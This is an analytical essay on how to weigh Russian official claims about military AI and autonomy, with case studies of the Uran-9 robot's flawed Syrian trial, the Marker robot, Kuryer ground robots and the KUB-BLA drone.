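# Assessing Russian AI When Official Statements Are the Main Source

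## What outsiders can and cannot see of Russian AI

Most of what outsiders know about artificial intelligence (AI) in Russia comes from Russian officials, arms makers and state media. In 2024 two analysts told Fox News that they regretted the lack of "trustworthy intelligence" and the heavy reliance on Russian government statements. They were Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Rebekah Koffler, a former US Defense Intelligence Agency officer. Koffler warned that the statements are often "exaggerations".

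Bendett was in effect complaining about his own sources. His report discussed in the article, CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), draws mostly on public statements, announcements and commentary in Russian-language media. This is open-source analysis, which uses speeches, journals, patents, videos, wreckage reports and other public material, without classified information. Nearly everyone outside government who studies Russian AI works this way. CNA, the research organisation where Bendett also works, did the same in a longer 2021 study.

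The state dominates Russian AI. Anna Nadibaidze found in *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (2022) that state-linked design bureaus and institutes employ most of the country's AI researchers, and that the state corporation Rostec is the largest developer of military systems. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and a national AI strategy followed in October 2019. The Ministry of Defence has an AI department, though outside accounts differ slightly on when it began. Katarzyna Zysk, in *Struggling, Not Crumbling* for the British defence think tank RUSI, dates it to 2021. Nadibaidze, in a 2023 article for the Canadian Network for Strategic Analysis, says the ministry announced it in August 2022.

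### Stages of a claim, kinds of autonomy

Claims about Russian AI refer to different stages, and most disputes start when someone confuses one stage with another. Nadibaidze's two surveys include an example of each stage.

| Stage | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | An official or a firm has promised the system | In January 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the space agency, said that four Marker ground robots would go to Ukraine and target Western tanks automatically |
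| Prototype shown | The maker has put a first example on view | In December 2021 the United Aircraft Corporation unveiled a prototype of the Okhotnik heavy strike drone and expected its use to begin in 2024 |
| Tried in the field | Troops have taken it into a war zone | The army sent the Uran-9 robot tank to Syria, where it had notable failures |
| Issued to units | Soldiers have it as regular equipment | Putin said in November 2021 that the forces had more than 2,000 drones in service |
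| Shown to work at scale | It has succeeded repeatedly, where others can see | Many Shahed drones, an Iranian design, have reached their targets in Ukraine, apparently without any target-recognition software |

A field trial is the easiest stage to oversell. In August 2024, Vasily Yelistratov, head of the Russian Ministry of Defence's AI department, spoke to the state news agency TASS at the Army-2024 arms show near Moscow. TASS's *Robots on display at Army 2024 arms show adapted to real warfare* (2024) reports his claim that troops in Ukraine had tested all the robots on display, "without any exception". The ministry published much the same words that day in *ARMY 2024 Forum shows robotics adapted to real combat conditions* (2024). Even if the claim is true, robots that failed in the field would still count as tested. When Breaking Defense looked for results in early 2024, after more than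 four months of frontline trials by both sides, AI-aided drones did not seem to have made any measurable impact.

"Autonomous" is similarly vague. Autonomy is a machine's ability to do a task without a human operator, so the word means little unless the task is specified. The task may be navigation. According to Russian press reports from 2021, the Marker robot patrolled the Vostochny cosmodrome alone and steered around obstacles using sensors and machine vision (software that recognises objects or terrain in camera images).

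A weapon may also use terminal guidance, tracking a target that a human has already chosen and steering itself onto it in the last part of the flight. The Lancet-3 has such a mode. It is a loitering munition, a drone that flies over an area and destroys itself by striking a target. The mode has sometimes failed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locks onto an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

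Autonomous target selection is a much bigger step, because the software chooses what to strike and no human confirms the choice. Reports from June 2023 credited a Russian S-350 air-defence system with detecting, tracking and shooting down a Ukrainian aircraft without human help. Zysk wants more evidence before accepting that. It is hard to see where that evidence would come from, because a video of a strike looks the same whether an operator or a program picked the target.

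### What counts as AI

Nadibaidze distinguishes automation, autonomy and AI. An automated machine predictably follows prewritten rules. An autonomous one performs a human function without such detailed rules, which makes it less predictable. AI is the ability of a computer to do what people associate with intelligent beings, and its branches, such as machine learning, can advance both automation and autonomy. By these definitions, Russia in early 2022 did better with automated and remote-controlled weapons than with anything that used machine learning. Most of its combat robots were still in development, and humans controlled the ones in use.

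Russian officials have the vocabulary to draw the same distinction. The 2019 AI strategy, as Zysk renders it, defines AI as technology that mimics human cognition and performs intellectual tasks as well as people do, or better. Russian military writing also separates *avtomatizatsiya* (automation, including remote control) from *intellektualizatsiya* (roughly, the addition of machine learning). But speakers use the words interchangeably, Zysk notes, and an officer who calls a drone intelligent at an arms show does not have to prove that it meets the definition.

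Loosely worded targets are easy to meet. In 2014 the ministry set a goal that 30 per cent of combat power should be robotised, or partly or fully autonomous, by 2025. It could have met that goal with many remote-controlled vehicles and no AI. Yelistratov has declared AI "present in all weapons, especially in high-precision ones", which can only be true if AI includes almost any guidance electronics. Nadibaidze argues in the 2023 article that the vagueness is useful to officials, who can apply the term to whatever weapon they are praising without explaining what the AI does.

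The best-known boast of this kind dates from Army-2024. Fox News reported that Yelistratov claimed Russia was "ahead of our foreign partners" in AI despite "attempts to isolate us at the technical level". It spelled his name Elistratov and called him a general, though the ministry's own release has him as a colonel. Fox News took "partners" to include China as well as the United States. Koffler, whom it asked for comment, thought a lead over the United States "highly unlikely" and placed Russia "close" to China. Neither Yelistratov nor Koffler offered anything that others could measure.

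Russian reports of the same event contain a smaller claim. On 13 August, the technology site www1.ru's *Некоторые технологии ИИ в России опережают зарубежные аналоги* (2024) ("Some AI technologies in Russia are ahead of foreign counterparts") quoted Yelistratov as saying that Russian technologies were ahead "in some aspects". The headline of www1.ru's *Ministry of Defense* (2024), published a day later, puts Russia ahead of the West in bringing AI into military equipment. The article's examples are unmanned boats and armoured vehicles that can run in unmanned mode. An unmanned boat may use AI, or a person on shore may be steering it. Within about two days, the claim had grown from being ahead "in some aspects" to a lead over the West and then, in American coverage, to a place at the front of the AI race. Some of the exaggeration comes from headline writers, including some who are not Russian.

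### Why officials exaggerate, and why they keep quiet

Zysk writes that officials and producers have two motives, to sell weapons to foreign buyers and to make the army look ultramodern at home and abroad. The Russian analyst Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, had already made the same point openly in 2017. He wrote that combat robots had become a symbol of the armed forces' revival, a promising export, and a signal that Russia was ready to challenge American technological leadership. That signal also serves deterrence, because an adversary who only half believes the claims about a weapon still has to plan for it.

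Some official statements also sound like sales pitches to buyers inside Russia. In October 2022 Sergey Chemezov, the head of Rostec, said that the corporation could supply two kinds of loitering munition in the "required amounts, if there is an order" from the ministry. Two months later Putin told the ministry's board that the army faced no funding restrictions. According to Rostec's *With All Guns Blazing* (2024), the corporation's companies also made most of what was on display at Army-2024. Rostec, the ministry and the colonel who vouched for the products all answered to the Russian state.

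Nadibaidze adds a less obvious motive, making strikes look lawful. In April 2022 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, credited "AI elements" with making Kalibr missiles more efficient. That July, Kalibr missiles killed more than 20 civilians in Vinnytsia. Representatives of the firm behind the POM-3 landmine said the mine could tell soldiers from civilians by itself. Toby Walsh and Lauren Kahn, outside experts whom Nadibaidze cites, think this is very unlikely to be technically possible.

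Silence is harder to explain, because people who keep quiet seldom give reasons. Secrecy rules account for part of it, since the ministry's main robotics programme, launched in 2014, is a classified document. Combat probably accounts for more. The U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment (2026) describes both sides in Ukraine devising new measures and countermeasures within weeks. A firm that explained how its drone navigates under jamming would help the enemy counter it. Sanctions may be a third reason. Bendett told Fox News that Russia gets electronics and software through willing partners and through others who do not know where the goods end up. Publicity would put that trade at risk.

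Anyone who treats every Russian claim as bluff will therefore miss real capabilities. In September 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's president, said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using AI-driven drones (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026). Ukrainian officials have their own reasons to stress the threat, but this judgement comes from the side under attack and points the opposite way from most Western commentary of 2022 and 2023.

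### What the statements are good for

Zysk and Bendett both defend the study of official statements because even a false claim about results can still show what the state wants. The Moscow Times' *Russian Defense Minister Says Robots, AI Key to Defeating West* (2024) reports a speech of 12 August 2024 in which the new defence minister, Andrei Belousov, named four conditions that must be met simultaneously for success in modern war. One was a management system built on advanced technology, including AI. The speech is fair evidence that Belousov wanted such a system, but no evidence that one worked.

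Official statements about AI are weak evidence on their own, because defence ministers around the world now mention AI and doing so commits them to nothing. They are stronger evidence when the state has also committed resources. Zysk reports that by September 2022 the Russian defence ministry's innovation directorate had supported more than 500 projects of all kinds, with 222 due for completion that year. In July 2022 the ministry adopted a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which became public at the United Nations in March 2023. These steps required at least staff time and formal planning, and they are consistent with what officials had promised in speeches.

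Bendett's CNAS report is the fullest attempt to read the material in this spirit. He starts from the gap between what Russia said about its forces before 2022 and what those forces then did in Ukraine, and expects a similar gap in AI. In May 2024 he found it difficult to estimate whether the defense ministry had really used AI-enabled weapons in Ukraine. It was easier to establish what the military wanted, which was better drones first, then AI to sort data and advise commanders, along with uses in information and cyber operations and probably in nuclear command. Russian military writers expected machines to replace people in the long run but insisted on keeping people in charge for now.

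According to Bendett, sanctions and the emigration of IT specialists were slowing Russia's AI work, and the government responded with central control, domestic substitutes for imports, closer ties between civilian and military research, and help from China. He concludes that Russia will trail the United States and China in the near to middle term but will remain a problem. More worryingly, he suggests that if the Russian government feels it is falling behind, it may accept more risk in how it deploys AI. This is conjecture about motives, which public statements cannot confirm or rule out.

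### Other evidence, and what it can show

State media are useful for names, dates and exact wording, as the history of Yelistratov's boast shows. They are poor corroboration for an official's claim because they usually quote the same official. Exhibits at arms shows prove that an object exists and that somebody hopes to sell it, but not that its software works.

Military journals are more useful than their reputation suggests for learning what officers worry about and what they would like to have. Koffler told Fox News in 2023 that the Russians had "big ideas articulated in military journals" but fell short in practice, so their efforts remained "largely aspirational". A journal article comes at an even earlier stage than the announcement of a weapon. Patents are a little more concrete, since they tie named inventors and institutions to a technical problem on a given date, but many never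 lead to products. Procurement records can provide more detail than most speeches, including the customer, supplier, price and deadline, but they do not show whether the goods arrived or worked.

Telegram, the messaging service on which Russian soldiers and military bloggers post, has pictures of weapons in use, including embarrassing ones, which none of these other sources can offer. But the people posting choose what to show, and some recent pictures are fake. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) describes bloggers and some army units posting AI-generated or AI-altered video to claim ground that Russian forces had not taken. The institute regards this as more a grassroots habit than a central policy, and thinks some units may be aiming the footage at their own military leadership. Outsiders should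 be slow to trust drone videos from units that fake footage in this way.

Wreckage is the hardest evidence to dispute. A teardown, the dismantling of captured equipment to identify its parts and software, can reveal a drone's processor, camera and sometimes its code, regardless of what the maker has announced, but not how many such drones fly or how often they hit their targets. The findings mostly reach the public through one of the warring parties, often through HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate.

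Outside assessments can also mislead, because they can look like independent evidence when they are not. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Capitalizes on Development of Artificial Intelligence in its Military Strategy*, from 2025, concludes that rapid development of AI has given Russia an advantage against Western weaponry. Its spending figures come from a Russian deputy prime minister and Russian news outlets. A reader who had already heard the deputy prime minister's speech might take the article as independent confirmation.

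### A narrowing view

Bendett remarks that public data on Russian military technology has shrunk since the invasion of Ukraine. Legal restrictions began to tighten a little earlier, in September 2021, when the Federal Security Service issued Order No. 379, a long list of military and technical subjects that are not state secrets but that a foreign power might exploit. Anyone who gathers such material for foreigners risks being labelled a "foreign agent", which brings reporting duties and stigma. A July 2022 law, in force from that December, extended the label to people the authorities consider to be under foreign influence, even if they receive no foreign money.

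Russia introduced wartime censorship on 4 March 2022 with a law that set prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the armed forces. An engineer or local reporter who knows that a drone does not work has a strong reason not to say so. The same month, the government allowed state companies under sanctions to keep their purchases and suppliers off the public procurement site. In April, the customs service stopped publishing its detailed trade statistics, which analysts had used to follow imports of chips and other parts. Telegram stayed comparatively open for longer, but in August 2025 the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began restricting it again, starting with voice calls.

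These measures restrict access to contracts, trade data and private testimony the most, and do not affect speeches or arms shows. Official statements therefore make up a larger share of the public record, even if officials say no more than before.

### What US intelligence has published

American intelligence agencies have satellites, intercepts and informants, but their public assessments add little about Russian AI. The U.S. Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026 has a section on AI that names China as the most capable competitor and does not mention Russia. The assessment's pages on Eurasia cover Russian ground forces, nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles, sabotage and disinformation, but not AI. The agencies write that AI has influenced targeting in recent conflicts, but they do not identify who used it.

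The format has changed too. Russia Matters' *US Intel on Russia* (2026) notes that the 2025 edition had a separate chapter on Russia, while the 2026 edition covers the country in a regional one. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that the 2026 edition discusses AI throughout, with disinformation the one gap. That omission is odd in Russia's case, since Koffler, for one, thinks Moscow has fewer inhibitions than Washington about AI-assisted propaganda.

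The Defense Intelligence Agency offered a few sentences more in the spring of 2026. Its director, Lieutenant General James Adams, told a House subcommittee in *Statement by Director, Defense Intelligence Agency* that Russia had used drones with "limited AI-enabled capabilities for navigation and target detection" in Ukraine since 2023. He also said that Russian hackers were building large language models into their attacks and that Russia lagged significantly in microelectronics. He said the war had slowed Russian research on some new technologies but had given the country a place to explore military AI.

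Adams's statement carries more weight than anything Yelistratov said, because it came from an agency that had secret sources and was not selling drones. According to the statement, AI-assisted drones have been used in the war since 2023, when Koffler was calling Russian efforts largely aspirational. Both judgements may be right, because "limited" is a broad term. Adams noted that further details were available at higher levels of classification, so the brevity of the public text does not show how much the agencies know. In that text he did not give drone numbers or hit rates, or say whether a human still confirms the target once the software has detected it.

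## The Uran-9 combat robot in Syria

The Uran-9 is a small tracked tank with no crew inside. It appeared in December 2015, when the state arms exporter Rosoboronexport announced that it would market the robot abroad from 2016. According to Army Technology, it is just over five metres long and weighs about ten tonnes. It carries a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and thermobaric rockets, which kill by blast and heat. A full set has four robots, a command vehicle and a transporter.

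An operator and a commander sit in an armoured lorry and drive the Uran-9 by radio, watching through its cameras. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, gives the designed control range as up to three kilometres, or six for a team of robots. The range matters because the robot is meant to keep soldiers out of the line of fire, and the enemy can shoot at the lorry if it has to follow a few hundred metres behind.

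The press often called the Uran-9 autonomous. Hollings did so in *Russia claims its unmanned drone-tank has seen combat in Syria*, though the same article mentions an operator up to three kilometres away. The robot did have a little autonomy in navigation. According to Sébastien Roblin's *This Is the Robot Tank Russia Used in Syria* (The National Interest, January 2019), it could steer around obstacles on a preset route if it lost its signal. Roblin also cited unnamed sources who claimed that it might find and engage enemies without human direction. Bendett thought in 2018 that it had to be operated remotely and that its developers had not yet achieved full autonomy.

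### The claim and the missing footage

On 18 April 2018, according to Bendett's report at the time, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu announced that the Uran-9 would appear in Moscow's Victory Day parade for the first time. In early May, days before the parade, Deputy Defence Minister Yuri Borisov confirmed to the state news agency RIA Novosti that the army had tested it in Syria. The agency added that, according to the ministry, the Uran-9 and the Uran-6, a mine-clearing robot, had proved themselves there. Kelsey Atherton's Defense News article quotes the Russian sentence with Bendett's translation, "well-proven", but the original is more complimentary, closer to "gave an excellent account of themselves".

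Hollings attributed that sentence to Borisov personally, although RIA Novosti had attributed it to the ministry. Another ministry statement, which Zee News quoted, was worded more carefully. It said that all the parade weapons were in service or in trial operation and that "most of the novelties" had been tested in Syria. A weapon that had failed every test could still fit that description. The National Interest's *Russia Confirms a Revolutionary New Tank Was Sent to Syria* nevertheless said that heavily armed robot battle tanks had arrived.

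Bendett was doubtful because he had seen no pictures. Russian media had shown the Uran-6 working in Syria, and he would have expected all the major outlets to cover the armed Uran-9 too, "given how proud Russian are of their remote-controlled tank". While following Russian robots in Syria, he had come across only one supposed sighting, a blurry photograph that turned out to show an old Soviet T-55 tank in Syrian government hands. He said the tests might have been secret, and did not conclude that the ministry was lying. He also recalled that when the makers of another robot, the Soratnik, spoke of "near-combat conditions" in extreme heat, many people assumed they meant Syria, though Russia has its own hot desert near the Caspian.

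The Uran-9 had been in Syria. Pictures of it there surfaced in late 2019, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2019), more than a year after the ministry's announcement. The earlier lack of footage was therefore a better indication of how the trial had gone than of whether it had taken place.

In June 2018, Bendett looked back at a test-range video the ministry had released and noticed that the robot fired its machine gun on the move but its cannon only when stationary. The range was a large field with a few obstacles, unlike a Syrian town.

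### What Anisimov reported

The details came from Andrei P. Anisimov, a senior research officer at the ministry's own 3rd Central Research Institute. He had presented the results of the Syrian trial at a conference at the Kuznetsov Naval Academy in St Petersburg from 3 to 6 April 2018, about a month before Borisov spoke. Western readers learned of his paper only in June, through Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank*.

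| | Advertised | Anisimov's findings in Syria |
|---|---|---|
| Control range | Up to 3 km | 300–500 m among low-rise buildings |
| Radio link | Protected against electronic warfare | 17 losses of control lasting up to a minute, and two lasting up to 1.5 hours |
| Target detection | About 6 km by day, half that at night | No more than 2 km |
| 30 mm cannon | Fire support for troops in battle | Six firing delays and one complete failure; no firing on the move |

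The rollers and suspension springs were also unreliable, and the robot needed frequent field repairs. One of its optical stations could not pick out enemy observation devices and kept producing false signals.

Some of these figures are hard to interpret because the published accounts do not give the length of the trial, the number of robots in it or the number of shots fired. Seventeen short losses of control would be dreadful in one afternoon but tolerable over several months, and the significance of six firing delays depends on how often the robots fired. The inability to fire on the move is clearer because it follows from the design. Neither the weapons nor the sights were stabilised, so they were useless while the vehicle was moving. Losing control of an armed vehicle for an hour and a half is also a serious problem, even if it happens only twice.

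In Bendett's summary, Anisimov judged that unmanned ground systems in general would be unable to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. Until then, he would use them once, preferably from a fixed position, against fortified targets and alongside other troops, with a repair crew close by. He also warned that an operator at a safe distance might struggle to understand what was happening around the machine.

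None of the English-language accounts reproduces the paper in full, and Bendett added the words "if true" to his own. The conference's number is also in doubt. Defence Blog calls it the tenth in its series, but *We Know What Lies on the Scales Now* (Karapetyan, 2022) describes the opening of the twenty-fifth in April 2022. If the conference is annual, the 2018 meeting was about the twenty-first, and a search for the proceedings of the tenth would lead to the wrong year. The paper's account does have some support from the Russian side. Wikipedia's *Uran-9* cites a RIA Novosti story of 19 June 2018 whose headline states that use in Syria had revealed the robot's shortcomings, six weeks after the same agency carried the ministry's praise.

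### How the numbers changed

Reporters changed Anisimov's figures when they repeated them. Roblin gave the control range as 300 to 400 metres. Army Recognition's *Strong failures of Russian Uran-9 unmanned ground vehicle in Syria* (2018) put it at "about 33 to 54 meters", which would put the command lorry very close to the robot.

A conversion error may explain why Army Recognition's figures differ from Anisimov's. Three hundred to five hundred metres is about 328 to 547 yards, and dropping a digit and then changing the unit back to metres would give roughly 33 and 54. The site's figure of 2.9 km for the advertised range also looks like a conversion, from 1.8 miles. This is a guess, but an error somewhere is much more likely than a second set of measurements. By Anisimov's figures, the robot had lost up to nine-tenths of its range, compared with about 98 per cent by Army Recognition's.

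The site also wrote "high-rise" buildings where Defence Blog and Bendett have low-rise ones. The mistake makes the robot look better, because tower blocks would interfere with any radio link, whereas Anisimov was describing failure among fairly low houses.

Repeated claims can also be mistaken for independent confirmation. Overt Defense's *Russia's Killer UGV "Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks"* (June 2019) described an internal report on the Uran-9 by the British arms company BAE Systems. A Spanish analyst had posted the report on Twitter. The quoted passages follow Roblin's article of five months earlier very closely, including the robot's "limited autonomous capabilities" and the wait of 10 to 15 years before such machines are ready for "such complex tasks". Overt Defense credited that forecast to an unidentified BAE analyst, although it was Anisimov's. A rival manufacturer's private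 assessment would be valuable evidence, but most likely somebody at BAE had summarised press coverage, and the press then reported the summary.

### Two voices from one ministry

Anisimov and Borisov worked for the same ministry, so the ministry's own researchers had described the failures before its leaders praised the robot. Whether Borisov had seen the paper is unknown.

Borisov and Anisimov were speaking for different purposes. Borisov was telling a state news agency, just before a parade, about a weapon on offer to foreign buyers. Roblin mentions a photograph of Min Aung Hlaing, the commander of Myanmar's armed forces, inspecting one. Anisimov was addressing specialists and had nothing to sell. His job was to find out what future robots would need, and he could hardly do that without explaining what had gone wrong with this one. Bendett thought Anisimov's candour might reflect the ministry's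 attitude towards the manufacturers, who had been advertising the Uran-9 for two years.

Anisimov also had interests, since he proposed work on secure communications, navigation without satellites, smaller sensors and better optics, and a research institute stands to gain from such proposals. This might tempt a researcher to dwell on faults, but it gives less reason to invent a count of 17 short failures and two long ones.

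Favourable accounts of the robot continued to appear. On 21 September 2018 Jane's, the defence publisher, quoted an unnamed industry source who claimed that the robot had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment" in Syria. The trade site C4Defence's *Russia's Uran-9 to be upgraded* (2018) repeated the claim three days later. Jared Keller, in an article for Task & Purpose, dismissed it with an obscenity. But in the Jane's text, which survives in Asymmetric Dialogue's *Russia upgrades Uran-9 combat UGV* (2018), the same source also said that industry was working on the robot's range, response time and data bandwidth. Those are much the same weaknesses that Anisimov had found. This list is better evidence of how the robot performed than the claim of "high performance", which the source did not support with any measurements.

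### Adopted, and adopted again

The robot's later history shows why the stages of a claim need separating. *Russia's Robot Tank Sucks, But Its Military Is Adopting It Anyway* (Keller, 2019) reports that Vladimir Dmitriev, director of the arms maker Kalashnikov, announced in January 2019 that the Russian army had adopted the Uran-9. Yet that November, RIA Novosti described "the virtual absence of a unified concept" for using military robots, as quoted in Defense One's *Russia's Military Is Writing an Armed-Robot Playbook* (2019). If Dmitriev was right, the army adopted the Uran-9 before it had settled how to use it.

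In April 2021 the chief of staff of the ground forces announced an experimental unit with 20 upgraded Uran-9s, but did not say when it would be ready. Shephard Media's *Russia promotes Uran* found that the doctrine was still unclear. The robot took part in the Zapad-2021 exercise that September, where it supposedly destroyed enemy units three to five kilometres away. Anisimov had found that it could detect targets only within two kilometres. The optics may have improved, or another unit may have located the targets for it. The drill was also scripted. In October, Cranny-Evans (2021) reported for Jane's, General Oleg Salyukov said that the ground forces would accept the Uran-9 into service during 2022, after large-scale tests to decide how many to buy. According to Dmitriev, they had already adopted it nearly three years earlier.

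Shortly before the invasion of Ukraine, Bendett told Atherton, in *Russia's Marker robot is a testbed for its next-gen military tech*, that the army might well send in mine-clearing robots but was unlikely to use combat robots in any significant capacity. By May 2024 he had found no sign of the Uran-9 in Ukraine, and StateWatch (2026), a Kyiv research centre, reported in an April 2026 survey of Russian ground robots that nobody had ever spotted it on the front line. The only Uran robots in use are the mine-clearers. StateWatch also recounts allegations of embezzlement against the developer and two of its contractors, which, if true, mean that some of the money meant for the robots was not spent on them.

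(StateWatch gives 19 losses of contact in Syria. It has evidently added the 17 to the two, so a reader can no longer tell a minute's silence from an hour and a half of it.)

### Marker and the Western tanks

The next robot to attract this kind of attention was Marker, a vehicle of about three tonnes that comes with wheels or tracks. The Advanced Research Foundation, a state body often compared to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, developed it as a test bed with the firm Android Technologies. Unlike the Uran-9, Marker was an autonomy project. In 2021 several Markers drove themselves through forest to a chosen destination.

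In January 2023, Dmitry Rogozin promised that Marker robots would target Western tanks automatically. Taken literally, his description of how this would work is of autonomous target selection. Each robot would hold an electronic catalogue of targets as they look in visible light and in infrared. Army Recognition quoted him as saying that once Abrams and Leopard tanks reached Ukraine, the robot would receive their images and could then detect the tanks and hit them with guided missiles "automatically".

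Bendett called the announcement mostly a PR stunt. In tweets quoted in Defense One's *Russian Robot Maker Working On Bot to Target Abrams, Leopard Tanks* (2023), he pointed out that the publicly known tests had covered shooting at small drones and finding a way through a forest. He added that nobody had been trying to destroy the robot during those tests, and that Western tanks would arrive with drones and other forces that would hunt it.

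On 2 February Rogozin announced that the first four Markers had reached occupied Donbas. According to his remarks in Ukrainska Pravda's *Former head of Russian Space Corporation sends Russian combat "robots" to Donbas* (2023), the team was only "starting to download target images" and still had to work out the combat algorithms and install the anti-tank weapons. In a 2023 analysis for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Bendett could not tell whether an operator would drive the robots, approve each shot or only be able to veto shots. He thought the robots would be more useful for reconnaissance, standing behind a wall with a small drone on a cable above them. He also suspected that Rogozin, a former official with good connections, was promoting himself.

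Bendett (2024), in *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War*, found no follow-up in state media or on the pro-Russian Telegram channels that had advertised the robots' arrival. A volunteer organisation with military ties, not the army, had been due to run the trial. Bendett thought that the trial, if it took place at all, was held in relative secrecy and probably in a controlled setting. State media continued to report progress elsewhere, claiming in August 2023 that Marker had learned to shoot faster and more accurately than a person.

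As with the Uran-9, an insider eventually gave an explanation. StateWatch reports that in December 2024 Rogozin, who had promoted Marker, wrote on Telegram that the military customer had lost interest at the demonstration stage. A month later, www1.ru's *Footage Emerges of Tests of the Long-Awaited "Marker" Combat Robot with "Cornet"* (2025) showed Marker being tested with Kornet anti-tank missiles. The robot was therefore still being tested with such weapons nearly two years after Rogozin had promised to install them at the front. An undated article on the Turkish site SavunmaTR reports that production is under way, but this would be surprising if the army had lost interest, and there is little other evidence for it. No public evidence has emerged of a Marker hitting a Western tank.

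### The robots that did arrive

While officials were promoting Marker, volunteers were building the much cruder Kuryer ("Courier"), a light tracked platform. Boris Rozhin, a pro-war blogger with more than 870,000 Telegram followers, headed the project and put the basic price at about a million roubles, or $11,000. The ministry's Platforma-M, a small armed robot from before the war, reportedly cost six times as much.

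Reports about the Kuryer are also hard to assess. In April 2024 a Telegram channel published a soldier's story in which several Kuryers surprised Ukrainian defenders with machine-gun fire and caused casualties. Bendett suspects that this may be the same attack as one filmed on 29 March, in which Ukrainian drones found and destroyed the robots. Both accounts could be accurate but incomplete. Still, the Kuryer is cheap enough that losing a few in an assault is acceptable, which would not have been true of the Uran-9.

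The number of Russian ground robots then grew quickly. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said in April 2025 that troops had received several hundred in 2024 and would get about ten times as many in 2025. Those figures are official, but StateWatch has separately identified at least 20 types in combat use against Ukraine, and says the Kuryer is the most numerous at the front. The robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay mines and sometimes shoot. Some have elements of AI, but people still drive them by remote control, and StateWatch says there is no real war of robots because their autonomy is weak.

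### What Russian specialists have written since

Russian specialists had anticipated part of this. In January 2021, Vladimir Tuchkov wrote in a Russian military weekly that robots like the Uran-9 were fit only for reconnaissance or low-intensity conflicts, because artillery would destroy them in a battle between armoured forces. Bendett reports that by March 2023, contributors to the ministry-affiliated journal *Military Thought* were recommending lightly armoured transport robots for supply runs, arguing that crewed vehicles were losing too many people.

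The bluntest recent judgement comes from Vasily Burenok, a professor who writes on weapons planning. His *Battlefield Robotization* (2025) argues that the role assigned to crewed vehicles has turned out to be "absolutely wrong". He writes that tanks can no longer break through defences and now fire from cover as armoured artillery. Ordinary lorries cannot safely come within 20 to 40 kilometres of the front. Soldiers carry the wounded out by hand under the threat of drones, and too many die on the way. Burenok proposes robotising every type of weapon, with remote-controlled machines taking over the tank's work.

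It is striking that a Russian journal printed Burenok's criticism in 2025, under wartime censorship. But he criticises whole classes of equipment and does not discuss the Uran-9 or Marker. The only Russian ground robot whose trials he describes is a mine-burning laser mounted on a Kuryer, and he reports that those trials were successful. Several of his sources are news sites and Telegram channels, so for recent events he relies partly on the same public material as Western analysts.

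He is as cautious about autonomy as Anisimov was. He writes that most of the tasks robots perform are still tactical, and that nobody has yet made groups of them work together on real combat tasks in unpredictable surroundings. Researchers still assume that such groups have benefits, because they have not been able to describe those benefits formally. His research priorities include reducing the operator's role and working out which jobs robots should do, a question the Russian army was already asking its suppliers in 2019.

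Anisimov's forecast of 10 to 15 years now looks too long. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes Ukrainian ground robots capturing a Russian position in April 2026, eight years after his paper. This single case does not prove a general capability, or a Russian one. His tactical advice has held up better. He recommended using each robot once, against fortified positions, and the machines StateWatch lists at the front include small tracked vehicles that drive explosives up to a dugout and blow themselves up.

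## The KUB-BLA drone and the search for AI weapons in Ukraine in 2022

Western analysts had a fairly detailed picture of Russian AI before the invasion of Ukraine, because CNA had surveyed it for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's AI office. CNA started with a newsletter every two weeks, which had run to more than twenty issues by the spring of 2021, and used it to find organisations and projects that deserved a closer look. In mid-2022 CNA was still reporting details as small as a new acting head for the body behind the state's Digital Economy programme and a regional code of AI ethics signed in Nizhny Novgorod.

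Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021) published the full survey, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, in May. It covered law, funding, universities, private firms, weapons and foreign partners in more than 220 pages. They read Russian laws, official statements, product information, military journals and conference proceedings, and relied more on Russian news reports for the military chapter. They warned that many of the people who speak and write about AI do not necessarily understand it. They had help from technical colleagues at CNA in judging what some reports meant, but did not present the survey as a technical review. It was much more useful for finding out who was working on what than for judging whether any of it worked.

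Edmonds and colleagues did not expect a technological breakout from Russia, though they found that the state took AI seriously and funded it, mostly through state-owned companies. Military thinkers agreed that the armed forces needed AI, mainly to manage information for commanders and to make machines more autonomous. They disagreed about whether a human operator would always have to be involved in decisions. Private firms were strongest in language processing and increasingly interested in computer vision. But some Russians worried that so much federal money discouraged risk-taking, and the country was short of specialists, partly because many had left for better-paid jobs abroad.

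Bendett and his co-authors wrote in Chatham House's *Advanced military technology in Russia* (September 2021) that Russia could gain an edge in collecting data to train its algorithms if it managed to test its new technologies in combat or something close to it. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began five months later.

### Wreckage in Kyiv

On 12 March 2022 a small drone fell on a building in Podil, a historic district in the centre of Kyiv, and set the roof on fire. Photographs of several more appeared within two weeks. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, note that the drone is recognisable in all of them, so each had either malfunctioned or been brought down by Ukrainian jamming. The drone was the KUB-BLA (also written KYB-UAV), a loitering munition with triangular wings about 1.2 metres across. It carries a payload of three kilograms and can fly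 for half an hour. Its maker, ZALA Aero, is the drone arm of Kalashnikov, which belongs to the Rostec group.

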